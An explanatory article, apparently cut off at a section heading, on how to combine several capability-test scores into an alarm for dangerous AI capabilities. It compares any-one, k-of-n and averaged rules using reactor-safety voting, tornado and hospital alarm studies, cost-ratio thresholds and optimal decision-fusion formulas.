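# Any-one-trigger, k-of-n voting and averaged-score rules for AI alarms

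## Alarms, indicators and three ways of combining them

An AI capability alarm is a rule that uses several measurements of an AI model to decide whether it may have a dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide a novice towards a biological weapon or to break into computer networks unaided. Developers usually run many tests for such capabilities on each model. The response to an alarm, such as delaying release or tightening security, is a single decision, so someone has to choose beforehand how to combine the scores into a yes or a no. Three rules cover most of the options. The alarm can fire when any score crosses its threshold, when at least a fixed number of scores do, or when the average score crosses a threshold.

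These rules can give opposite answers on the same results. Suppose a developer scores a model from 0 to 100 in five areas and sets an alarm threshold of 60 for each.

| Area | Score | Reaches 60? |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 92 | Yes |
| Chemistry | 35 | No |
| Hacking | 30 | No |
| AI research | 28 | No |
| Persuasion | 25 | No |

Only the biology score crosses its threshold, so the any-one rule fires and a rule that requires two of the five scores does not. The mean is 42, so a rule that requires an average of 60 does not fire either. If the model can do dangerous work in biology, the two-of-five and average rules have missed it. But the biology score may be wrong, perhaps because the test questions had leaked into the training data, and in that case the any-one rule has delayed a release unnecessarily.

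### The terms and the rules

A few terms recur whenever people compare such rules.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | One measured quantity that evaluators compare with a threshold | The score on a biology test |
| Threshold | The level that a score must reach to count as a warning | 60 points out of 100 |
| Alarm | The combined decision that a dangerous capability may be present, which sets off a stated response | Two of five scores reach 60, and the developer delays the release |
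| Hit rate | The probability that an indicator or alarm fires when the capability is present | Of 10 models that can help make a pathogen, 9 reach 60: 90% |
| Miss | A failure to fire when the capability is present; its probability is 100% minus the hit rate | The tenth model stays below 60: 10% |
| False-alarm rate | The probability that an indicator or alarm fires when the capability is absent | Of 100 models that cannot help, 5 reach 60: 5% |
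| Base rate | The probability, before testing, that the capability is present in the model tested | Evaluators expect 2 in 100 such models to have it: 2% |

An alarm's hit rate and false-alarm rate generally differ from those of the indicators that feed it. How they differ depends on the rule used to combine the indicators.

Suppose an alarm uses n indicators, each with its own threshold. The any-one rule fires when at least one indicator reaches its threshold. The k-of-n rule fires when at least k of them do, so the any-one rule is the case k = 1, and k = n requires every indicator to reach its threshold. The averaged-score rule puts the indicators' scores on a common scale and fires when their mean reaches a single threshold.

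When all the indicators share one scale and one threshold, as in the example, the any-one rule depends only on the highest score (92) and the 2-of-5 rule only on the second highest (35). Raising k can therefore switch an alarm off but never on. With the thresholds held fixed, the any-one rule catches everything the 2-of-5 rule catches, but it also produces all of the 2-of-5 rule's false alarms and some additional ones.

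The averaged-score rule uses the size of each score, whereas a counting rule treats a 92 and a 61 the same because both are above the threshold of 60. The designer has to choose the threshold for the average separately. If it stays at 60, the average can reach it only when at least one score does, so this rule never fires unless the any-one rule fires too. If the designer lowers it to 50, five scores of 55 set off the alarm even though no indicator has crossed its own threshold. With the lower threshold, averaging can therefore detect a broad, moderate rise that counting would miss.

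### Voting in plant shutdown systems

The counting rules have a long history in reliability engineering, particularly in equipment that shuts down a chemical plant or nuclear reactor when a quantity such as pressure or temperature leaves its safe range. This equipment can fail to act when it should, which corresponds to a miss. It can also shut the plant down when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a spurious trip and which corresponds to a false alarm.

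A spurious trip normally leaves the plant in a safe state, but Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives reasons to treat it as a safety problem as well as a cost. Frequent trips undermine operators' trust, and operators who no longer trust a system may bypass it. Every investigation and restart is also another opportunity for human error. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, add cases in which the trip is itself the hazard, such as an airbag that inflates during normal driving. They also point out that the sensor need not be broken, as when a fire detection system responds to reflected sunlight. The leaked test questions in the biology example cause this sort of error, because the test works as built but responds to the wrong thing.

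The NRX research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, is an early case of a switch from an any-one rule to k-of-n voting. As Breckon and Collins describe it in *Control and Safety in the Operation of the NRX and NRU Reactors*, the original 1947 system amounted to an any-one rule. A danger signal from one monitoring device or the failure of a single instrument shut the reactor down, and it tripped 275 times a year. In 1958 the operators triplicated the instruments, arranged them in three channels and required a danger signal in two channels for a shutdown. A signal in only one channel produced a warning. By 1961 trips had fallen to 63 a year.

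It is hard to say how much of that fall came from voting, because Breckon and Collins do not separate its effect from those of two other changes. From 1954 the operators had stopped the less important signals from shutting the reactor down at low power, and the automatic power control they introduced in 1958 made one formerly frequent type of trip rare. Breckon and Collins also mention that having three channels let staff take one out of service and test it while the reactor ran.

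Other designers had met the same difficulty. In *Control System Philosophy from the Nuclear Reactor Field*, Pearson recalled in 1968 that earlier safety systems had used so much redundancy that lost running time became important, and that majority logic became popular as a way to avoid this. The later CANDU power reactors, also Canadian, have two independent shutdown systems, each of which must be able to stop the chain reaction alone. Each uses two-out-of-three logic internally to reduce unnecessary shutdowns, according to Koclas in *Reactor Control and Simulation*.

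Engineers write these arrangements as "koon", short for "k out of n", where k is the number of devices that must signal danger to trigger the shutdown and n is the total number of devices. In 1oo2, either of two sensors is enough. In 2oo2, both must signal, and in 2oo3, any two of the three must. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, a guide from the consultancy Kenexis, illustrates the trade-off between them with figures for a sensor that, used alone, fails to act 3.3% of the times the plant needs it.

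A 1oo2 pair of these sensors fails on only 0.14% of occasions, but spurious trips double because either sensor can cause one. With a 2oo2 pair, spurious trips fall to less than a thousandth of the single sensor's rate, but failures to act double to 6.6%. A 2oo3 system fails on 0.43% of occasions and trips spuriously about 500 times less often than a single sensor. Both rates are three times those of the better pair, but far lower than a single sensor's. This is why 2oo3 is popular in plants that need high reliability but cannot tolerate the shutdowns that come with 1oo2. It requires a third sensor and more complicated wiring. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, since they match a calculation in which sensors fail independently and no single cause disables several at once.

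A k-of-n system acts when at least k of its n sensors fire. It can therefore act when needed even if n − k sensors fail to fire, and it can avoid a false trip even if k − 1 sensors fire wrongly. Lundteigen and Rausand give both formulas, which produce the following values.

| Arrangement | Sensors that can fail to fire (n − k) | Sensors that can fire wrongly (k − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | 1 | 0 |
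| 2oo2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2oo3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2oo4 | 2 | 1 |

The two tolerances always add up to n − 1, so with a fixed number of sensors, each increase in k lets the group tolerate one more false firing but one fewer failure to fire. Improving one tolerance without reducing the other takes an extra sensor, and 2oo3 is the smallest arrangement that can tolerate one error of either kind. After one unit fails, the group can't tolerate a second error of the same kind. According to *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, if one unit of a 2oo3 group fails in the tripped position, the remaining two behave as 1oo2, and if it fails in the opposite position, they behave as 2oo2.

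Ye works through the case of five sensors, which is also the case of the five AI scores. A 2oo5 system acts when two sensors report danger, so two false readings are enough to cause a spurious trip, and at least four of the five sensors must be free of false readings to avoid one. The same hardware is therefore 2oo5 for acting on danger and 4oo5 for avoiding spurious trips. In general, a system that is koon for acting is (n − k + 1)oon for avoiding spurious trips. This switch is easy to overlook, and Ye notes that a technical report from the instrumentation society ISA fails to make it in its formula for the spurious trips of 2oo4 systems. In the AI example, the any-one rule can tolerate four indicators that fail to fire but none that fires wrongly, while the 2-of-5 rule can tolerate three that fail to fire and one that fires wrongly.

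The same reactors also use averaging, but in the controls that hold power steady rather than in the shutdown systems. Pearson describes designs in which three control channels act together. If a faulty channel stays connected, its error must be kept small enough for the other two to compensate. Passing on only the median of the three signals avoided many of the difficulties of averaging, and by 1968 it was the more common method. The median of three readings is above a threshold exactly when at least two of the readings are, so applying a threshold to the median is equivalent to a 2oo3 vote.

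### Redundant and complementary indicators

Counting votes this way assumes that the sensors in a group measure the same quantity, such as the pressure in one vessel, which plant engineers can usually take for granted. If one of three sensors reads high while the other two read normal, the most likely explanation is a fault in that sensor. Indicators that measure the same quantity are redundant. The AI equivalent would be three separately written tests of the same biological skill.

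The five scores in the example are mostly complementary, meaning each covers a capability the others do not, so a low score in hacking is weak evidence about biology. The lone 92 may be an error or the only score that correctly reflects the danger, and the other four scores are little help in telling which.

If the one indicator that fired is correct, the model has a specialised capability, which is a dangerous capability that raises the indicators of one domain and leaves the others unchanged. The 2-of-5 rule can tolerate three indicators that fail to fire, but here four do not fire, so the alarm misses the capability. All four are working properly. The hacking test, for example, has correctly measured a model that is poor at hacking. The fault-tolerance table does not cover this case, because in a redundant group a sensor that does not fire during an emergency is by definition broken.

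Plant engineers also have complementary measurements, and they do not usually combine them by voting. *Modelling and Optimization of Safety Instrumented Systems* (Torres-Echeverria, 2009) uses the example of a chemical reactor with one temperature and one pressure measurement, where a high reading of either cuts off the supply to prevent a runaway reaction. This is an any-one rule across different quantities. Where each quantity has several sensors, engineers use voting among the sensors for that quantity, then apply the any-one rule to the results.

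Reactor designers disagreed about how strict the voting should be. Under "local coincidence", two sensors of the same quantity must agree before the reactor shuts down. Under "general coincidence", any input can trip its own channel, and two tripped channels are enough even if different quantities tripped them. Bates, Epler and Oakes (1968) report on the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge, which used general coincidence with three channels of seven inputs each. Its operating experience was entirely satisfactory, although some designers expected local coincidence to cause fewer spurious shutdowns. If each channel has its own sensors, a real excursion in one quantity shows up in several channels and shuts the reactor down under either scheme. For AI alarms, the more useful point is that neither scheme requires two different quantities to be dangerous at once, whereas a 2-of-5 rule over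 five domains does.

Two-out-of-n voting with a large n is a partial exception. Torres-Echeverria cites industry guidelines from the Center for Chemical Process Safety that recognise it, usually where the dangerous condition can arise in several distinct places. Sensors in different places are partly complementary, and a condition confined to the area around one of them would not produce two votes. This voting rule makes sense if the condition tends to spread to a second sensor in time for the alarm to be useful, but a model's skill in biology has no comparable tendency to raise its hacking score.

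The very large reductions in spurious trips do not carry over to AI tests either. In Ye's formulas, independent faults trip a 2oo3 group spuriously only if a second sensor fails before someone has repaired the first. Repairs often take less than 100 hours, so this is extremely rare. An AI test has no such repair window. Each indicator gives a result for the model under test, and if its false-alarm rate is several per cent, the chance of two wrong crossings on the same model is far higher than one in a million.

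A set of AI indicators is likely to be a mixture, with perhaps three biology tests that largely repeat each other and one hacking test that measures something separate. Counting them all as n = 4 hides this difference. It is more informative to check, for each pair of indicators, whether a capability that raises one should also raise the other. If it should, disagreement between them is a sign of error, which a vote can filter out. If the two need not rise together, a rule that requires both will fire only for a model that is dangerous in both ways, or for one that is dangerous in one way and has a wrong score on the other indicator.

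## Deciding what the alarm must catch and what each error costs

The designer has to name the capability the alarm should catch before choosing a rule, because whether two indicators should rise together depends on that capability. It helps to write down the event the alarm is for, when the tests take place and what response follows.

"Dangerous capability" is too vague a description of what the alarm must catch, because nobody can calculate an error rate for it. The hit rate depends on which of the tested models count as having the capability. If one reviewer counts any model that can exploit known software flaws and another counts only models that can find new ones, they will classify the models differently and get different hit rates from the same test results.

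Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful*, recommend working from the decision to the threshold in four steps. In their example, a decision maker must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure.

1. The decision maker settles how the results will be used. Here experts will interpret them, and the decision covers the next year and one jurisdiction.
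2. The threat is narrowed to insiders, meaning developers who already work for the infrastructure operator.
3. This determines which capabilities matter. An insider needs little help with scouting the network from outside, but does need to move from one machine to another inside it while still able to run malicious code.
4. The threshold is the ability to do this with a high probability of escaping standard security software.

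Gekker and colleagues want experts to be able to agree on whether a result crosses the threshold, and they want any argument about how the threshold is defined to happen at the design stage. Their advice comes from practice, and they say it still needs experimental validation.

Defining the event precisely also lets us tell when an alarm is false. Gekker and colleagues describe a test in which a model must find and exploit a flaw in some code. If the task was in the training data, the model may solve it from memory, so the test measures how well the model exploits known flaws rather than how well it researches new ones. A high score could then be a true alarm for exploiting known flaws but a false alarm for researching new ones.

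When and how often developers test a model matters because the model can change during development and error rates apply to each test. If a developer tests a safe model every month using an indicator with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%, assuming independent errors. The interval between tests also determines how long a miss lasts before the next chance to correct it.

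| Element | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The model is dangerous | The model can, or will before the next scheduled test, help an untrained insider move through an operator's network undetected by standard security software |
| Test occasion | During development | Every three months, and again before release |
| Response | Take appropriate action | Two more weeks of expert testing before outside users get access |

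### When a response is worth its cost

Let p be the probability, given the test results, that the capability is present. Let C_false be the loss from responding when it is absent, and C_miss the extra loss from failing to respond when it is present. Responding risks an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_false, while doing nothing risks p × C_miss. Responding is the better choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

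which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

C_miss is the harm a response prevents minus the cost of the response, since responding has a cost even when the danger is real.

Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model with the dangerous capability causes a loss of 100 units, while withholding any model, dangerous or not, causes a loss of 20. Withholding a dangerous model therefore saves the developer 80 units. Suppose also that extra testing causes a loss of 2 units and, for simplicity, always gives the right answer. Testing a dangerous model and then withholding it loses 22 units, 78 fewer than releasing it.

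| Response | C_false | C_miss | Respond when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | 2 | 78 | 2.5% |
| Withholding the model | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Both thresholds compare the response with doing nothing, so one set of indicators can be used for two alarms. The developer orders extra tests when the results put the probability above 2.5%. If there is no better evidence by the release date, the developer withholds the model when the probability is above 20%. A model at 12% gets the extra tests, but that probability alone would not justify withholding it. Google DeepMind also uses a two-step response, with an early alert below the level it treats as critical.

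### Why a mostly false alarm can be useful

The probability to compare with these thresholds depends heavily on the base rate. For example, if 1% of the models tested have the capability, a single indicator with a 70% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has the following expected results in 10,000 tests.

| | Capability present | Capability absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator fires | 70 | 495 | 565 |
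| Indicator does not fire | 30 | 9,405 | 9,435 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 70 of the 565 alarms, or about 12%, are true. Most are false because safe models outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. With the same indicator, 61% of alarms would be true at a base rate of 10%, but only 1.4% at a base rate of 0.1%. Designers rarely know the base rate well, so they should repeat the calculation for a range of base rates.

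Such an alarm can still be worth having because it changes what the developer should do. Before the test, the probability is 1%, which is too low to justify either response. If the indicator fires, the probability rises to 12%, which is enough to justify extra testing; otherwise it falls to 0.3%.

With the invented costs, releasing all 10,000 models without an alarm results in a loss of 10,000 units, or 100 for each of the 100 dangerous models. Using the indicator to order extra tests reduces the loss to 5,530 units: 1,130 for the tests, 1,400 for withholding the 70 dangerous models they confirm, and 3,000 for the harm from the 30 that are missed. Withholding every model that set off the indicator would instead result in a loss of 14,300 units, more than having no alarm.

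Tornado warnings in the United States are also mostly false. Lim, Liu and Egnoto report in *Cry Wolf Effect* that forecasters warn of about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes and that about three in four warnings are false alarms. Forecasters call the share of warnings that turn out to be false the false-alarm ratio, which is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate. In the table above, the rate is 5% and the ratio is 88%.

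### Whether people stop responding

These calculations assume that reviewers respond fully to every alarm. If reviewers who have seen many false alarms act on only half of the true ones, a 70% hit rate is effectively 35%. Studies looking for this effect in tornado warnings and hospital monitoring have found conflicting results.

The largest reported effect comes from casualty records. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, though casualty records don't show whether anyone ignored a warning. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes,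 or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of each event about what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action, even after the analysis controlled for family circumstances and several other factors. The correlation between a county's ratio and taking shelter was weak, at about −0.2. It is also hard to explain, because people's own ratings of how often false alarms occurred in their area did not predict what they did. About 65% rated the frequency as 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official ratio in most areas was above 50%. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result and note that much of the earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no such effect.

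Lim and colleagues also found no sign that false alarms reduced protective action. They surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States in 2016 and matched the answers to county records. The county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. People who believed that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report acting, and the largest change in feeling after a false alarm was relief. However, the county ratios averaged 87% to 88%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. With so few people from places with reliable warnings, the surveys may have been unlikely to detect an effect.

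Two hospital studies by the same lead researcher show a similar reversal. In the first, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*). Among alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the general ward were nonactionable, which includes both false alarms and correct ones that needed no treatment. Nurses responded more slowly when the same patient had produced more nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. The sample was too small to adjust for workload, so busy shifts could account for some of the delay.

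A larger study did adjust for other factors and found that recent nonactionable alarms made no difference to response time. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives its results for 38 nurses and 100 children, where only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. Nurses responded much faster to lethal heart-rhythm alarms, with a median of 1.2 minutes against 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They also responded in 5.5 minutes if the patient's earlier alarms had required intervention, against 10.7 minutes if they had not. Bonafide's group suggests that nurses use such details to judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to be an emergency.

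A failure to respond may therefore be a reasonable judgement. In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), nine nurses decided, without further assessment, not to respond to 67% of the alarms they heard from outside the room. Their most common reason was reassuring context, such as the medical team already being with the patient. Staff have also deliberately disabled alarms in some cases, according to the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, in which 30 of 48 studies of alerts reported negative effects.

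It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes overload, where people have too much to process, from desensitisation, where they have seen the same alert too often. A release committee that gets a few alarms a year is unlikely to be overloaded, but it could still learn to discount an indicator that has always been wrong. Unlike a nurse, it also has a motive to do so, because acting on the alarm delays the company's product. The second hospital study suggests that an alarm should state which capability it concerns and how severe the danger would be, so that reviewers can tell a serious warning from a routine one.

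### What the two errors cost in AI

There is much less evidence about how much harm each error does in AI. Gekker and colleagues describe both errors but give no figures for either. A test that misses a dangerous capability may lead to risky decisions. A test that is too strict may restrict development or deployment unnecessarily, so people lose some of the model's benefits. It may also make decision makers distrust the test when a real risk appears.

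Some of these costs come from the safeguards that a positive result triggers. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's approach of introducing protections against misuse if its tests show that a model is capable of causing severe harm. These protections include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and limiting access to vetted users. After a false alarm, the company would pay for them unnecessarily, and some legitimate users could face refusals or lose access. Shah and colleagues also discuss removing a dangerous capability from the model, but they say this remains technically elusive and may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical.

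A false alarm can even reduce safety. Shah and colleagues want AI to help repair flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers can use AI to exploit them. Withholding a model that is good at this work, because of a mistaken hacking alarm, would delay those repairs.

In the same approach, a negative test result supports the argument that a model lacks the capability and so needs no protections. A miss can therefore put a dangerous model into use without safeguards designed for that danger. C_miss is the additional harm that results, which depends on how soon someone notices. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add restrictions once it discovers the error. If it has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, it cannot recall the copies.

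A designer who lacks figures for a particular model can at least record what each error would affect.

| Cost | Error that causes it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | False alarm | Days of release lost, and what users would have gained in that time |
| Added safeguards | False alarm | Staff time, computing costs and any loss of performance |
| Refusals of legitimate users | False alarm | Harmless requests refused and suitable applicants turned away |
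| Harm before detection | Miss | Time until discovery, number of users with access and the range of possible damage |

Most of the harm from a miss and part of the loss from a refusal fall outside the company, so a developer that counts only its own losses will get a different threshold from a regulator that counts everyone's. Industry has a similar split. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the safety standard IEC 61508 classes a spurious activation as a safe failure, while OREDA, a collection of reliability data from the oil and gas industry, treats it as critical because it interrupts production.

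### The dispute over the cost ratio

People who agree about the test results may still disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Shah and colleagues take a precautionary view of severe harms, which they define as incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They argue that these harms require preparation before there is clear evidence of the capabilities behind them, because waiting to observe the harm first would be too dangerous. This suggests a very high C_miss. However, they limit their precautions by prioritizing risks whose development they can foresee and leaving more speculative ones to later research.

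The objection to treating a miss as vastly worse than a false alarm is that it justifies a permanent alarm. If a miss is a million times as bad, the threshold probability for responding is about one in a million, and few tests could push the probability below that. If a miss is infinitely bad, the threshold is zero, and the developer should respond to every model whatever the tests show.

We can use the example indicator to find where this begins. If r is C_miss divided by C_false, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + r). There are about 7 safe models for each dangerous one when the indicator fires (495 to 70), and about 314 when it does not (9,405 to 30).

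| Cost ratio r | Best policy with this indicator |
|---|---|
| Below about 7 | Never respond |
| Between about 7 and 314 | Respond when the indicator fires |
| Above about 314 | Always respond |

The objection is correct that the indicator no longer affects the decision above a ratio of 314, but this does not show that the ratio is wrong. If the response is a small burden compared with the harm, it may make sense to apply it to every model as a standing precaution rather than wait for an alarm.

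The precautionary argument also has a limit, because the ratio r depends on the response as well as the danger. In the worked example, r is 39 for extra testing but only 4 for withholding the model, although the harm from a dangerous release is the same in both cases. Shah and colleagues' case for acting before the evidence is clear concerns research and preparing safeguards, which cost less than withholding a model indefinitely. Anyone who uses a high ratio to justify withholding a model has to show that the harm is large compared with the cost of withholding it, including the benefits people would lose.

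The two sides may not need to agree on a number. One reviewer could put the ratio for extra testing at 20 and another at 200, and both should still order the tests when this indicator fires and not otherwise. If their estimates fall on opposite sides of 314, a better indicator may resolve the disagreement. Raising the hit rate from 70% to 99%, with the false-alarm rate still at 5%, would leave only one dangerous model among the 9,406 that did not set it off. The decision would then depend on whether the indicator fires at any ratio up to about 9,400. Someone who considers a miss hundreds of times worse than a false alarm therefore has a strong reason to want a very high hit rate, even if it brings some additional false alarms.

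## Calculating the errors of any-one and k-of-n rules

The 70% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate in the cost example were for a single indicator. An alarm that combines several indicators has its own hit rate and false-alarm rate, which the designer can calculate from the indicators' rates. The calculations below assume that indicators err independently, meaning that a wrong result on one doesn't change the chance of a wrong result on another. Real tests often share causes of error, which can change the figures considerably.

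### Five indicators that can all detect the capability

Let h be the hit rate of each indicator and f its false-alarm rate. If f is 5%, the probability that one particular pair out of five indicators fires wrongly while the other three do not is 0.05² × 0.95³, or 0.21%. Five indicators contain ten different pairs, so the probability of exactly two false firings is 2.1%. In general, the probability of exactly i false firings among n indicators is

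C(n, i) × f^i × (1 − f)^(n − i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i indicators from n. This is the binomial formula. A k-of-n rule gives a false alarm when k or more indicators fire, so its false-alarm rate is the sum of these terms from i = k to i = n.

When the capability is present, each indicator fires with probability h instead of f. The alarm misses if fewer than k indicators fire, so the probability of a miss is the sum of C(n, i) × h^i × (1 − h)^(n − i) for i from 0 to k − 1. For the any-one rule, the false-alarm rate simplifies to 1 − (1 − f)^n and the probability of a miss to (1 − h)^n.

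With five indicators, a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the formulas give these results.

| k | False-alarm rate | Probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 47.2% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 83.2% |

A single indicator has a 5% false-alarm rate and misses 30% of the time. The 2-of-5 and 3-of-5 rules improve on both rates. The any-one rule almost never misses, but it flags more than 20% of safe models.

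Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987) proved in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* that, for identical, independent sensors, voting needs at least three indicators to produce this kind of improvement. Two of the example indicators show why. The any-one rule gives a 9.75% false-alarm rate and a 91% hit rate, while requiring both gives 0.25% and 49%. Choosing between these rules by coin toss gives 5% and 70%, the same rates as one indicator alone. With three indicators, the 2-of-3 rule gives 0.7% and 78%, which are both better than the rates of one indicator.

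The any-one rule's false alarms increase quickly as designers add indicators. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes a screen that flags an abstract when at least one of its 23 detectors of AI-written text does. Each detector's threshold lets it wrongly flag about 1% of human-written abstracts. If the errors were independent, the combined screen would wrongly flag 20.6% of human-written abstracts.

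### A capability that only one indicator can detect

Now suppose the capability is specialised and raises only the biology score. The biology indicator still has a 70% chance of firing. The others fire only by mistake, each with a 5% probability, whether or not the model is dangerous. The false-alarm rates stay the same, but the miss rates rise.

| k | Misses when all five can detect it | Misses when only one can |
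|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 99.0% |

The any-one rule misses when the biology indicator fails to fire and none of the other four fires by mistake, which has a probability of 0.30 × 0.95⁴, or 24.4%. The 2-of-5 rule misses when the biology indicator fires alone (0.70 × 0.95⁴ = 57.0%) or when it does not fire and at most one other indicator does (29.6%).

The usual advice to require agreement assumes that a real danger sets off several indicators. A specialised capability should set off only one, so a second vote can come only from an error. The 2-of-5 rule catches 13.4% of these models, and each catch requires at least one indicator to fire wrongly. Making the other four indicators more accurate would therefore make the rule worse at catching the dangerous biology model.

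Even the any-one rule's 24.4% miss rate is slightly optimistic if reviewers investigate only the domain that set off the alarm. A biology indicator alone would miss 30%, and the any-one rule misses fewer only because another indicator sometimes fires by mistake when the biology indicator stays below its threshold. Reviewers might then examine the model's hacking skills, find nothing wrong and release it, so 30% is the more realistic figure for this kind of alarm.

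### Which rule costs least

The cost formula from the previous section can be used to compare the rules on the same 10,000 tests, which include 100 dangerous models. Each false alarm counts as 1 unit and each miss as 100. The 2-of-5 rule gives about 224 false alarms on the safe models. If all five indicators can detect the capability, it also misses 3.08 dangerous models on average, which adds about 308 units. The total is about 531 units when the unrounded figures are added.

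| Policy | All five detect it, miss costs 100 | All five detect it, miss costs 1,000 | One detects it, miss costs 100 | One detects it, miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-one (k = 1) | 2,264 | 2,483 | 4,683 | 26,675 |
| 2-of-5 | 531 | 3,302 | 8,883 | 86,819 |
| 3-of-5 | 1,642 | 16,319 | 9,912 | 99,016 |
| Respond to every model | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Never respond | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

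When all five indicators can detect the capability, the 2-of-5 rule has the lowest expected loss if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The any-one rule has the lowest expected loss once that ratio passes about 711, so it is the better choice at 1,000. When only one indicator can detect the capability, the any-one rule has the lowest expected loss above a ratio of about 32, including at 100.

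At a ratio of 1,000, however, responding to every model is better than using any voting rule for the specialised capability. It gives a loss of 9,900 units, compared with 26,675 for the any-one rule. Responding to every model becomes the better choice at a ratio of about 314, the same as for the single indicator in the previous section, because the four extra indicators cannot detect the capability and so do not make it safer to release a model that sets off no alarm.

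Some dangerous models may be broadly capable and others specialised. If missing a dangerous model is counted as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the any-one rule is better than 2-of-5 once specialised models make up more than about 29% of the dangerous ones. The 2-of-5 rule raises far fewer false alarms, but it misses so many specialised models that the any-one rule can be better even when most dangerous models are broadly capable.

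### The optimal way to combine votes

Comparing k = 1, 2 and 3 does not show whether a different kind of rule would do better. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, restrict attention to rules in which an additional firing can never switch the alarm off. Five indicators allow 7,581 such rules, of which only five are k-of-5 rules.

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best rule for fixed indicators that each report yes or no and err independently. The rule gives each result a weight based on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result when the capability is present divided by its probability when it is absent. If indicator i has hit rate h_i and false-alarm rate f_i, the weights are

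- ln(h_i / f_i) if it fires, and
- ln((1 − h_i) / (1 − f_i)) if it does not.

The first weight is positive and the second negative for any indicator that fires more often on dangerous models than on safe ones. The alarm fires when the sum of the weights reaches the threshold

T = ln[((1 − b) / b) × (C_false / C_miss)],

where b is the base rate. Taking logarithms allows the designer to add the weights instead of multiplying the likelihood ratios. The rule is equivalent to calculating the probability that the capability is present and checking whether it is high enough to justify the response.

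In the example, an indicator is 14 times as likely to fire for a dangerous model as for a safe one (0.70 / 0.05), so a firing has a weight of ln 14 = 2.64. A result below the threshold has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.95 and a weight of −1.15. All five indicators have the same two weights, so the sum of the weights depends only on how many fire.

| Indicators that fire | Sum of weights | Probability that the capability is present |
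|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.76 | 0.003% |
| 1 | −1.97 | 0.14% |
| 2 | 1.82 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 5.61 | 73% |

Each additional firing raises the sum by 3.79, so comparing the sum with a threshold is the same as requiring a minimum number of firings. This is how the rule reduces to k-of-n for identical, independent indicators. In general, k is the smallest whole number that is at least

(T + n × ln[(1 − f) / (1 − h)]) / ln[h(1 − f) / (f(1 − h))].

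With a 1% base rate and a cost ratio of 100, T is ln(99 / 100), or −0.01. The formula gives (−0.01 + 5.76) / 3.79 = 1.52, so k is 2. With a cost ratio of 1,000, T is −2.31 and the result is 0.91, so k is 1. These values of k match the lowest-cost rules in the cost table, and no other rule based on the same five yes-or-no results can have a lower expected cost.

The table also shows why a lone firing lowers the probability from 1% before testing to 0.14%. The other four indicators would probably have detected the capability if it were present, and they did not fire. If a capability raises only the biology score, the other four indicators have equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their likelihood ratios are 1 and their weights are zero. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a result provides no evidence either way. The lone biology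 firing then raises the probability from 1% to 12%.

Usually the designer does not know which domain to worry about. If the 1% base rate is divided equally among specialised capabilities in the five domains, a lone firing raises the overall probability to about 3%. That still justifies a response at a cost ratio of 100, where the threshold is 0.99%. Using the weights for a broad capability can give the wrong answer, because under those weights the other four results count as evidence of safety.

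### Why unequal indicators should not have equal votes

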